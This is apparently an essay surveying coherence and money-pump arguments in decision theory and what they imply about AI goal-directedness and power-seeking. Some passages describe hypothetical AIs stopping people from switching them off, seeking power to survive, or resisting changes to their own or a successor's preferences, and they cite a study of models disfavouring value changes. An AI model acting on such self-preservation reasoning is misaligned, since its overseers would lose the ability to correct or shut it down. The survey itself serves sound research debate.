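Some causal decision theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it would still look best to someone who knew they were going to make it. None of the three choices in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. A buyer who knows he will take box 1 would rather have box 2, and vice versa. A buyer who knows he will take neither expects both to be full and wants to buy one. If he can randomize, taking each box with 50% probability is ratifiable and makes money. But the seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomize, and then no choice is ratifiable.

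Imprecise probabilities are a more promising defence. The buyer could use several sets of probabilities, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the set that gives it the lowest expected value. He would then decline both boxes here but still take both in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this one of the better ways to modify CDT. But such a buyer avoids the loss without maximizing expected utility in the ordinary sense, whereas the coherence argument was meant to support the conclusion that avoiding such losses requires maximizing it.

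Critics can also object that the case is irrelevant because CDT was not designed for it. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this objection to complaining that someone has tested a car underwater. They reply that the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantage. They add that people will want a theory for predictable agents anyway, including AI systems that run as computer programs.

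### Safe options that the buyer turns down

Another way to defend CDT is to accept the sure loss. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows CDT would pay to commit itself to taking one box if the predictor had not yet examined it, but would take both boxes afterwards. CDT's defenders can explain this change because a commitment made before the examination affects what goes in the box. In the twenty-cent case, nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday and the buyer learns nothing new before Tuesday.

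Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, rejects CDT but thinks that an agent who takes a sure loss need not be irrational. He discusses a variation on a case of Ahmed's, in which an agent chooses between boxes and then has to bet on whether a predictor foresaw its choice. An agent that follows CDT may take a sure loss of $15 when it could have had a sure gain of $25. Spencer compares the agent's earlier and later selves to players in a prisoner's dilemma and thinks that both choose rationally.

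Spencer bases his own objection on another case. An envelope contains $40, and two boxes together contain $100. If the predictor expected the agent to take one box, she put the whole $100 in the other. If she expected it to take the envelope, she put $50 in each box. The agent's estimates for the two boxes must add up to $100, so it values at least one at $50 or more, and an agent that follows CDT never takes the envelope. Now suppose this agent first chooses between a room where it gets $35 and a room where it faces the envelope and boxes. If the predictor is almost perfect, the agent expects to pick an empty box in the second room, so it takes the $35. Spencer argues that a rational agent should not need to protect itself from its own choices, and would go into the second room and take the $40.

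*Frustration and Delay* presents a case in which the agent gives up free money. One of two boxes contains $1 million. The agent can take a box now, or take $1,000 now and choose a box in five minutes. A brain scan has already predicted, with near certainty, which box it will eventually take, and the million is in the other one. The paper stipulates that taking the $1,000 affects neither which box the agent picks nor where the million is.

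If the scan is 99% reliable, a CDT agent values taking the $1,000 first at $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, because it treats its later choice as something to forecast. Its estimates for taking a box immediately add up to $1 million, so at least one of them is $500,000 or more, and it turns down the $1,000. The agent only forgoes a gain, so this is not exploitation. However, it does have a best option here, unlike an agent that forgoes a gain when facing an endless series of offers.

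Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replies to Spencer with Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. Suppose an agent assigns a 50% probability to the prediction that it will take the envelope and 25% to each box. With r(p) = p², it values each box at (0.75² + 0.25²) × $50 = $31.25, so it prefers the $40 in the envelope. Since it expects to take the envelope, it goes into the second room. Solomon adds that people who think risk aversion is irrational can dismiss the intuition in favor of the envelope as another instance of that irrationality, though he admits that this does not clearly explain the choice between the rooms.

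Under the same rule, a buyer who thinks each box has a 50% chance of being full would decline the Adversarial Offer, since each box would be worth −$1 + 0.5² × $3 = −$0.25 to him. But a seller who predicts his choice correctly 90% of the time could put in $9. Each box would then look worth −$1 + 0.5² × $9 = $1.25 to him, and she would still make $0.10 on average. This kind of risk aversion makes the buyer harder to exploit, but he can still be exploited. It also violates independence, one of the four axioms.

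In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Wolfgang Schwarz defends causal decision theory against an argument from Ahmed. Pressing a button costs $1 if a predictor foresaw the press and pays $1 if she didn't. Before learning the result, the agent can take a bet that pays $0.50 if the prediction was right and costs $1.50 if it was wrong. Ahmed argues that an agent that thinks the predictor probably foresaw a press will press the button and take the bet, for a certain loss of $0.50. Schwarz replies that the agent should keep deliberating. As it leans toward not pressing, it becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw this. The best stable choice is then to leave the button alone and take the bet, with an expected gain of $0.50.

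This does not help with the Adversarial Offer, where the buyer has no stable choice. Deliberation could leave him undecided between the boxes. Whether he then loses money depends on whether the seller can predict how he will break the tie.

### Losses under evidential decision theory

The buyer could avoid being exploited by this seller by switching to EDT, but EDT loses money in other cases. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. An agent that follows EDT and sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice can no longer be evidence about what is in them. A good predictor foresees this, so such agents nearly always find the million missing and leave with $1,000. Before looking, they would pay to commit themselves to taking only the box that might hold the million.

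In a case called XOR Blackmail, from the philosopher Ben Levinstein and the AI researcher Nate Soares, the predictor takes money directly. A homeowner has heard a rumor that the house has termites, which would cost $1 million. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either the house has termites or the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter, and not both. Once the letter arrives, paying is excellent evidence that there are no termites, so EDT recommends it. CDT recommends ignoring the letter, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. A homeowner who always pays gets the letter only when there are no termites, and so loses $1,000 and gains nothing.

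EDT can also lead an agent to refuse free information. In Elga's short play *Newcomb University* (2020), a professor who follows EDT is about to give a visitor an electric shock. Last week, a predictor gave the visitor twenty shocks if it foresaw that the professor would hold back, and none if it foresaw that she would go ahead. The professor wants the visitor to suffer as few shocks as possible, and shocking her now is strong evidence that she escaped the twenty. When the visitor tries to say what happened last week, the professor covers her ears, because either answer would persuade her not to give the shock, and this would be evidence that the visitor had already suffered twenty. Elga adds in a note that EDT would even favor inflicting a small extra punishment to keep the visitor quiet.

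The play also has a professor who follows CDT and keeps putting his finger in electrical outlets that predict whether he will. Elga thinks the two professors face essentially the same decision. He concludes that at least one of our reactions to the two scenes must be mistaken, not that both theories are wrong.

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) had already described a set of bets that guarantees a loss to followers of EDT. It adapts a puzzle about a woman, Beauty, who wakes with no memory of having woken before. In this version, she wakes once on Monday and once on Tuesday. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite color to Monday's.

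Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Then, each time Beauty wakes in a white or black room, he offers a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey.

| Monday | Tuesday | First bet | Bets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White | Black | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black | White | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
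| Black | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

The first bet pays 21 on average, so Beauty accepts it under either theory. If she then wakes in a white room, there are three equally likely possibilities: it is Monday and a grey room will follow, it is Monday and a black room will follow, or it is Tuesday and she has already been in a black room. The second bet therefore has a 2/3 chance of winning. Under CDT, its expected payout is 2/3 × 33 = 22, less than the price of 24, so she refuses. Under EDT, accepting in the white room is evidence that she also accepts in the black one, so she expects to win twice if she wins at all. The bet is then worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts and loses 2 overall, however the coins land.

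The bookmaker uses no information that Beauty lacks, and he doesn't predict anything. But followers of CDT can be exploited in such puzzles too. In the original version, Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes. Christopher Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book against followers of CDT who answer 1/2. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) later gave one, in a generalized version of the puzzle, against those who answer 1/3.

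An AI whose operators regularly erase its memory is in much the same position as Beauty, so these cases may be more realistic for AIs than for people.

### Choosing a policy in advance

The buyer could avoid both the $0.20 fee and the boxes if he could commit on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that he cannot bind himself this way. They also consider a modified CDT on which he follows the policy he would have committed to earlier, which is resolute choice applied to predictors. Under this theory, he refuses to pay the fee on Monday because buying nothing on either day is better. But if he faces only the original Adversarial Offer, with no earlier decision, he still buys a box.

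Following the plan that CDT would have favored at the agent's first decision also makes trivial decisions matter. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday, CDT would favor a commitment to take only the opaque box, because the commitment would influence Friday's examination. So the agent takes only that box on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, the agent's first decision would come after the examination, and it would take both boxes.

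Updateless decision theory, which AI safety researchers developed, avoids this dependence on when the first decision happens. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything. Functional decision theory, from Yudkowsky and Soares, gives similar advice in many cases. Its agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure recommended a certain act, given that a predictor may have worked out the same recommendation. Both theories recommend taking only one of the transparent boxes, even when the agent can see that the other contains $1,000.

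In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and is certain that nobody will ever blackmail them again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", because this person is already being blackmailed. He also denies that followers of the theory always do better, since someone could set out to punish them for following it. An engineer who wanted an AI to resist blackmail could instead have it follow causal decision theory and make it vengeful.

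Schwarz may be right about what the victim should do once the letter has arrived, but his example of the engineer shows that this is a different question from what kind of agent is worth building. A forecast about AI depends mostly on the second question. Predictors make the two questions differ more, because an agent's disposition can cost it money before it has made any choice.

Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, thinks that updatelessness undermines the case for expected utility. In a comment on the post *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, he suggests that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that agents stop caring about a possibility once they see that it didn't happen. He thinks Yudkowsky's pizza essay makes this mistake when an agent sees how a coin landed and then evaluates its choice as if the other result had never been possible.

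This is the principle that only the options an agent can still reach matter, and Gustafsson's argument for independence also needs it. The transparent boxes provide a more practical reason to reject it than Machina's claim that past risks still count. Agents that ignore the possibilities their observations have ruled out usually find $1,000, while agents that stick to the best policy usually find $1 million. An agent that rejects the principle for this reason need not accept it when dealing with the broker. It could keep Allais's preferences, choose one policy for the whole lottery and never pay the $100.

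But this removes an argument for expected utility without providing one against it. Updateless and functional decision theories are usually stated in terms of expected utility, with the agent ranking whole policies by their average results. Garrabrant argues that an updateless agent doesn't have to rank them that way. It might prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to either outcome for certain, as the mother with one treat does. Since it chooses a whole policy once, it makes no later choice that someone could exploit by playing it against the first. The complete class theorem still applies to policies, but only for an agent that already has numerical utilities and cares about their average.

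### Programs that a seller can run first

People can protect themselves from the seller by being hard to predict, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a deterministic computer program cannot do this if its source code is public. The seller can run the program to see which box it takes, so the prediction is always right and the program loses exactly $1 on every Adversarial Offer. If a defender of CDT insists that its followers must be unpredictable, they must also say that no such program can follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

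Soares makes the same point about feasibility in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He says that people can add accurate predictors of an algorithm to the world, and that the algorithm does better if it takes them into account.

Choosing partly at random gives a program only some protection. Suppose a seller has a copy of an AI and runs the sale a hundred times in private. If the AI takes box 1 in seventy of those runs, she puts $3 in box 2 and leaves box 1 empty. If the AI behaves the same way in the real sale, it finds the money only 30% of the time and loses $0.10 on average. She can repeat this with every other copy of the AI, and none of them learns what happened to the rest. The loss per sale is small, but unlike the dean's up-front fee, it can recur as often as the buyer agrees to trade.

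Developers who noticed these losses could stop them in several ways. They could train the AI to refuse such boxes, as EDT would, without committing it to pay when it receives the termite letter. They could have it use imprecise probabilities or follow a policy set in advance. Or they could leave its decision theory unchanged and keep its weights secret, so that sellers had no copy to practice on.

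## Apparent losses that fit some utility function

Bales describes a trader who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The trader ends up where it started, three pennies poorer, like the candidate in the dean's office. It seems to prefer bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots.

But perhaps the trader cares about when it has each fruit. Suppose it assigns a utility of 0.01 to a penny and these utilities to holding each fruit at each of three times.

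| | Apple | Banana | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Time 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Time 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the trader keeps its apple throughout, its total utility is 1. If it stops after the first trade, the total is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and if it stops after the second, 2 − 0.02 = 1.98. If it makes all three trades, it gets the highest total, 3 − 0.03 = 2.97. The exact numbers don't matter as long as, at each swap, the trader values the new fruit over the old one by more than a penny.

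On this description, the trader has lost nothing needlessly. It spent its pennies on a banana at time 1 and a carrot at time 2, which it couldn't have gotten for free. The dean's candidate could defend paying the $60 in the same way, by claiming to have wanted a few minutes as an assistant professor and then a few as an associate professor.

### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

The same construction works for any behavior. *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) defines a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the agent would take action a after history h (everything that has happened so far), and 0 otherwise. Every agent maximizes its own version of this function. Even a robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility by this standard, and nobody can exploit it.

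Ngo (2019) examined the objection further in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* and concluded that Shah was broadly right but had made the issue seem simpler than it was. Ngo later lost confidence in his two definitions, but not in the main point. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's reasoning to two premises: every behavior maximizes some utility function, and not every behavior is goal-directed. It follows that maximizing a utility function does not imply being goal-directed. Fernandez accepts that this is technically sound but thinks it overlooks an important connection between the two.

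Supporters of the coherence argument therefore face a dilemma about how finely they may describe outcomes. If any description is allowed, every agent maximizes expected utility and none is exploitable. Capable AI will then act as an expected-utility maximizer, but so will incapable AI, and knowing this gives us no information about what either will do. We can't use Shah's function to predict the twitching robot's next move, because we have to know that move before we can write the function down.

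If only some descriptions are allowed, the argument can make predictions, but much of their content comes from the restriction. If we assume that the trader cares only about its money and the fruit it ends up with, we can predict that it won't pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the fruit it started with. But we can predict this only because we assumed that it doesn't care about holding a banana for a while. All the earlier money pumps rely on a similar assumption about what the agent values.

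This second option is less damaging than the first. Knowing that the trader cares about money and its final fruit does not tell us whether its preferences among fruits contain cycles, so the exploitation argument still adds something. The restriction is also often obvious for a particular system. For instance, the owner of a trading program looks at how much money it has made by the end of the day. The difficulty is greater for an argument meant to apply to any capable AI, whatever its developers built it to do.

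### Which differences an agent may care about

Philosophers have tried to restrict how outcomes can be described by asking which differences between them a rational agent may care about. John Broome argues that without such a limit, the requirements of rationality would not meaningfully constrain an agent's preferences. His principle is that two outcomes count as different if and only if an agent may rationally prefer one to the other.

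Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* adopts a slightly different rule from Broome's, on which two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The two rules give different results when outcomes are so unlike each other that rationality requires a preferential gap. Since no preference between such outcomes would be permitted, Broome's rule would treat them as the same, which seems wrong. Gustafsson's rule treats them as different, because a preferential gap is not indifference.

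An example of Broome's shows how such a rule works. A traveller prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. If one may reasonably care about being a coward, the apparent cycle disappears, because staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, and only the first is cowardly. Gustafsson thinks the traveller has no good reason to care in itself that the alternative was Rome, so that fact does not create a further outcome.

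His rule seems to have trouble with differences too small to notice. For the coffee drinker who can't taste a single extra lump of sugar, it would arguably treat one lump and two as the same outcome, and two and three as the same, but not one and three. Gustafsson answers that the cups with one and two lumps do differ noticeably in how they compare with the three-lump cup, since only the one-lump cup tastes different from it.

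The rule doesn't quickly settle the fruit trader's case. Many people want a banana at breakfast and an apple at lunch, so it matters to them when they have each fruit. If the trader makes all three trades in ten seconds and eats nothing, it is much harder to see why it should care about the timing. Gustafsson uses the same kind of judgement to dismiss an agent that values keeping to its plan as an end in itself.

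These judgements may settle whether the trader is rational, but they don't restrict what an AI can be trained to want. A program that received a reward for every completed trade could learn to swap fruit in circles all day. If Gustafsson is right, it may be irrational for the program to care about trading for its own sake. But the program would get exactly what its training rewarded, so losing pennies would not give it a reason to stop.

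Bales proposes instead that we use what we can learn about AI to restrict the set of utility functions. Researchers could study the goals that current training methods produce, assuming that later methods will resemble them. Or they could argue that capable systems will tend to have simple utility functions, which are easier to compute with. He admits that needing this knowledge is a serious drawback, since part of the original argument's appeal was that it required so little knowledge of future systems.

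Bales adds that one must also restrict an agent's beliefs. A trader that cares only about money, but believes each swap will earn it a dollar, would also pay all three pennies. He suggests assuming that capable AI will have fairly accurate beliefs.

### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *a simple toy coherence theorem*, restrict outcomes by time, giving value only to the final state. They consider a system that moves between states in a series of steps and stops at a fixed time. At each step it takes an action, which may depend on the time and the current state, and the action and current state fully determine the next state. A policy specifies the system's action in every state at every time.

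A policy is optimal for a given set of values if it always leads to the best final state the system can still reach. If all final states are equally good, any policy is optimal. According to the theorem, some policies are optimal only in that trivial case, and these are exactly the policies whose choices conflict in a way that links all the final states.

A robot in a three-room house can move from any room to any other in one step, but its policy is to stay where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it ends there when it could have ended in the bedroom or the hall, so the policy is optimal only if the kitchen is at least as good as either. The same reasoning applies when it starts in the bedroom or the hall. All three rooms must therefore be equally good, so a preference about where the robot ends up cannot explain its behavior.

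The general proof works backward from the final states, assigning each earlier state the value of the best final state the system can reach from it.

1. Suppose the system sometimes moves to state A when it could have moved to B, and at the same time step sometimes moves to B when it could have moved to A. If the policy is optimal, A and B must have the same value at that time.
2. The final states that the policy reaches from A and from B must then be equally good.
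3. If conflicts of this kind link the first final state to the second, the second to the third, and so on through all of them, every final state must have the same value.
4. If they don't link all of them, one can sort the final states into groups that must be equally good, and rank the groups so that the policy never chooses a lower one over a higher one. The policy is optimal for that ranking.

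This gives Wentworth and Lorell an answer to the triviality objection. They agree that any policy would be optimal for some set of rewards if one could also attach a reward to every step. But they think coherence concerns utility over something specific, rather than over anything at all, and has content mainly when an agent acts now to influence something much later. The theorem also needs no traders or exploiters, so it avoids the complaint that nobody will bother to set up a money pump. It extends to approximately optimal policies, for which conflicting choices show that two states are nearly equal in value.

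But the theorem is not strong enough for the coherence argument. It produces a ranking of final states in a setting without uncertainty, so it doesn't show that an agent must weigh gambles by expected utility. Wentworth and Lorell call it a toy for this reason, and say the proof fails if the agent is unsure what state it is in.

The fruit trader's trades can be optimal even if its preferences are only about final states. It could have finished with an apple and all its pennies, but it finished with an apple and three fewer pennies. This is optimal for a trader that prefers that final state to any other. To call the trades a mistake, we have to add a second restriction, that the trader prefers more money to less.

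The robot that stays put doesn't suffer a loss either. If it has no preference among the rooms, or has preferential gaps between them, no other room would have been better for it. The theorem shows that the robot isn't trying to reach any particular room, but doesn't show that it should be. One reader of *a simple toy coherence theorem* objected on similar grounds, granting that maximizers with utility functions of this restricted kind may well be dangerous but asking why we should expect a superintelligence to be one of them.

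If developers score an AI on how its tasks turn out, policies that waste steps or go round in circles will score badly, and training may lead the AI to care about results. This is a good argument, but it depends on a claim about how developers will train AI, and no coherence theorem can establish that claim.

### What turns a maximizer into an agent with goals

An AI that maximizes expected utility is goal-directed only if its choices also consistently make certain outcomes in the world more likely across varied situations. AI Impacts notes that coherence excludes no behavior, so it cannot guarantee goal-directedness under any definition that excludes some behavior. Grace argues only that there is pressure toward goal-directedness.

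The first assumption to add is that the AI's utilities depend on lasting states of the world, not just on its own actions. Shah's twitching robot might behave identically on an ordinary day to a robot whose goal is to twitch as many times as possible in its lifetime. But the second robot has a reason to look for a reliable power supply, repair its motors, and stop people from switching it off, while the first will twitch until it breaks.

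Requiring simplicity helps rule out the most contrived utility functions, such as a list of everything an AI happens to do. But it doesn't rule out the first robot's, since "twitch now" is about as simple as a preference can be.

Goals must also be broad in scope to support the usual worries about AI. Bales gives the example of a function that assigns 1 unit of utility to each chess game won, with no limit on the number of games or on when or where they take place. A system with that function could always use more time and more computers. A system whose only goal was to win its current game before noon would also be goal-directed, but would have much less use for either.

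*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that definitions of goal-directedness based on behavior are too permissive unless qualified, so just observing whether a system behaves as if it had a goal may not let us avoid these assumptions. A stone that wants cheese but cannot move is already doing the best it can, because it can do only one thing. A naive test would therefore count it as goal-directed toward the cheese and toward everything else outside its influence.

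MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that avoids this result by scoring a system zero when it cannot affect the goal, as with a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. The paper argues that altered versions of the stone example are still a problem for this measure. It also argues for a measure that separates being optimized toward a goal from being able to reach it. A weak AI may persistently pursue a goal and fail, and a test based only on success would not detect that pursuit.

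### Power-seeking when the goals are unknown

If we assume that an AI maximizes expected utility over final outcomes, we can make some predictions about it without knowing which outcomes it wants. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) models this ignorance by giving an agent random utilities. Any assignment of utilities is as likely as one that rearranges the same numbers among the outcomes. We don't rule out any assignment in advance, but we assume that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent among all outcomes.

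He measures power by the range of lotteries over final outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one choice leaves open every lottery that another does, and more, a random agent is more likely to take the first. If the first choice extends the agent's range in every direction, so that it could do slightly better whatever it wanted, the agent is almost certain to take it, and would accept some risk to get it. Survival usually increases power in this sense, because a destroyed agent can influence nothing, and a surviving one can still get roughly the same result by sitting idle.

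Few real choices are this clear-cut, because most options close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will tend to choose. His example, with ten possible outcomes, compares two options. One lets the agent eliminate any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each.

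| | Eliminate one outcome | Raise one outcome to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent content with all but one outcome | 100% chance of a good result | 92% |
| Agent content with only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

The agent that is easy to please prefers protection from the worst case, while the one that is hard to please prefers a better chance at the best case. We can't predict which option an AI will take without knowing something about what it wants.

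The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximizer could do better than that, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. So Tarsney thinks his results are most informative about AIs with a realistic chance of dominating everyone else. We may learn little from them about AIs in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want.

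These results also depend on how finely one describes outcomes. Tarsney's agents can reach the same final outcome by different routes, so one choice can leave open every outcome that another does. If each outcome included the route that led to it, two different first steps would never share an outcome, and his two strongest results would never apply. A weaker result compares only the size of the range of outcomes each choice leaves open. It would still apply, but it would show only that a random agent is at least as likely to take the larger range as the smaller.

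Tarsney acknowledges that an agent may dislike seeking power in itself, in which case no prediction is certain. He suggests that someone who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect a dislike than a liking, so a weaker tendency toward power could remain. But developers do know something about their systems and can try to train an aversion to power into them, and Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random. He is also skeptical of coherence arguments, and assumes expected-utility maximization without relying on them.

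### Predicting an agent whose goals are known

Knowing an AI's goals doesn't always make it predictable either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, with the goal of having as many patients as possible recover. Observers know this goal, and they know that the AI correctly predicts the effects of each treatment in its training environment. They may still be unable to predict which treatment it will choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

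At least two models of how the body works fit all the training data equally well but disagree about the new patients.

| Share of patients who recover | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In training | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, on the first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, on the second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI might have learned either model, and its behavior in training would not show which. It maximizes expected utility either way, but it picks treatment 2 under one model and treatment 1 under the other.

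Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when observers can exclude a decision in cases like this. Excluding one is easier if the new condition was already common in training, or if observers have seen the AI master several environments. If the AI learns only that the causes of some variable have changed, and not how, observers can't exclude any decision.

The next step is to drop the assumption that observers know the AI's goal. In training, the AI may have picked up a notion of recovery that differs from the one the doctors record. Suppose that when the doctors record a recovery, the AI agrees at least 90% of the time. In the original case, the AI's expected recovery rate for the new patients could be at most 40 percentage points higher with treatment 1 than with treatment 2. Now the difference could be as much as 64 points, so observers know less but still know something. If observers assume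 no connection between the two notions, any preference between the treatments is possible.

The coherence argument alone leaves observers in that last position, because its conclusion is only that the AI has some utility function. Bales wonders whether, once we know enough about an AI's goals to make expected-utility theory informative, we will learn more from that knowledge than from the theory. He would still use the theory as one model alongside game theory and less formal ideas about what it is to have a goal.

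## Whether training removes exploitability: company boards and language models

In an example from Bales, a company's three-member board decides by majority vote. Suppose the members are choosing a site for a new factory and rank the possible sites like this.

| Board member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board has cyclic preferences even though none of its members do. Alice and Bob prefer site X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the company has already settled on X, a consultant who charges $10,000 for each change of plan can win a majority for Z, then for Y, then for X again. The company has then paid $30,000 to return to its original plan.

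Many company boards vote by majority, though one might expect competition between companies to eliminate a decision rule with such an obvious weakness. Bales suggests that the weakness rarely costs them much, or that majority voting has benefits that outweigh the cost. Both explanations seem plausible. To exploit the board, the consultant would have to know how each member ranks the sites, and the members would have to forget what they had just paid for. A rule against reopening a decision within a year would stop him without removing the cycle. Letting Alice decide everything would give the company consistent preferences, but the company would lose what Bob and Carol know, and nobody could overrule Alice.

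Bales makes the same point about democracies. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X, so the country's policy can cycle. Democracies have survived competition between countries for wealth and military power.

He admits that these comparisons are far from decisive. A company's survival depends on many things besides its voting rule, so competition selects voting rules only crudely. Training scores a vast number of separate decisions and adjusts the system as it goes, so it could remove a cycle that competition would leave alone, provided that the cycle lowers the score.

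Bales also raises the possibility that greater intelligence makes an agent easier to exploit. Psychologists have observed that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility. A more intelligent agent notices more differences between its options and forms preferences about them, so its preferences have more ways to conflict.

### The price of immunity

Like the board, most agents meet few people who could exploit their preferences, and those people usually have easier ways to cheat them. Bales therefore thinks immunity to exploitation is worth less than it seems. He leaves open whether AI is different, because an adversary might get hold of an AI's source code. This difference could be important, since someone with a copy of a model can privately give it thousands of choices and map its preferences, which nobody can do to Alice.

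Immunity also has drawbacks. One is that it takes effort developers could spend on something else. An AI that trades shares will probably lose more money by misunderstanding the market than by having cyclic preferences, so its developers may do better to teach it finance. Bales grants that with enough effort they could fix both problems.

Another difficulty is computation. An agent deciding which of forty items to buy faces about a trillion combinations if each item's value depends on which others it has. Some researchers argue that an AI cannot avoid this problem by acting as if it maximized expected utility, because an agent that always made the same choices as a maximizer would have solved the same problem in some other way. Bales thinks this rules out exact maximization in complicated situations but not a good approximation. An agent can also simplify the problem by ignoring small differences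 between outcomes, but it then loses some detail about the world.

Only the third cost gives an AI a reason not to correct its successor's preferences. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor without the cycle might prefer A to C and pay to replace C with A, which the original AI would regard as paying to make things worse. This matters only if the AI cares about which outcome happens, not just which one it gets itself.

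There is a little evidence that models have preferences against such changes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which the models' preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models' ratings fell more as the reversal became more severe. Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not show that current models resist changes to their values. Such preferences also matter only to the extent that AI systems, rather than people, decide how to train other AI systems.

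Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits, so we should not expect it. He accepts the weaker claim that development will push AI toward approximate immunity, especially in situations that are likely to arise and where someone is likely to take advantage.

### Where the pressure would come from

Omohundro expected AI systems to find and repair their own weaknesses. Bales is unsure that they will modify themselves in this way, but self-modification is only one of three routes to coherence that Grace identifies. The people or processes that produce an AI may have reason to make it coherent, and coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones.

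Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership whose only advantage over the $5 one is morning classes the user can't attend. An ordinary series of sales offers led to this loss, without anyone studying the assistant's preferences to design a money pump.

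Grace argues that if the assistant in fact wants its user to have money and a good membership, but weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. It doesn't matter, in her view, that an observer could invent a utility function that makes these purchases optimal, as one can for any behavior. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other cannot agree on whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The second car is more likely to move, because the couple may resolve their argument.

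The comparison works because we can ask the couples what they want. For an AI, it is much less clear what counts as an internal preference separate from its behavior, and Grace concedes that the idea needs more work. Her argument is stronger where it relies on the user, who can see the gym's bill and complain to the developers.

Grace also argues that becoming more coherent usually makes an agent more goal-directed. Suppose an AI values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones. If it becomes more coherent, it will probably settle on a figure such as twelve, and is unlikely to adopt an unrelated goal. It will then waste fewer balls and get more of what it already wanted. This seems right for an agent that already has something like goals. But the pressure to become coherent cannot be overwhelming, since, as Grace observes, hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture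 have not made humans coherent.

Yudkowsky's Arbital article makes the strongest claim about such pressure, but it includes exceptions. It says that no real agent can be perfectly coherent. For example, an AI asked how likely a theorem is to be true may give a lower probability than if asked about the theorem and a certain lemma together, because mentioning the lemma suggests a proof. This is one reason his prediction covers only damaging violations that humans could foresee. He adds that developers might produce a powerful AI by running fixed algorithms on a huge amount of hardware and preventing it from modifying itself, in which case the usual pressures might not affect its flaws. He advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if an advanced AI turned out not to be coherent.

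### When optimization leaves flaws in place

Bales notes that training happens in particular environments, citing Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety. Dai's first objection to Yudkowsky's prediction is that developers can't train or test an AI in every situation, so an AI that chooses consistently in familiar situations may not do so in new ones. The gym assistant might learn to handle memberships sensibly and still make the same mistake with insurance. Dai allows that sufficiently varied training might produce an AI that explicitly maximizes expected utility in every situation, though it might then be very hard to predict what the AI would value in unfamiliar ones.

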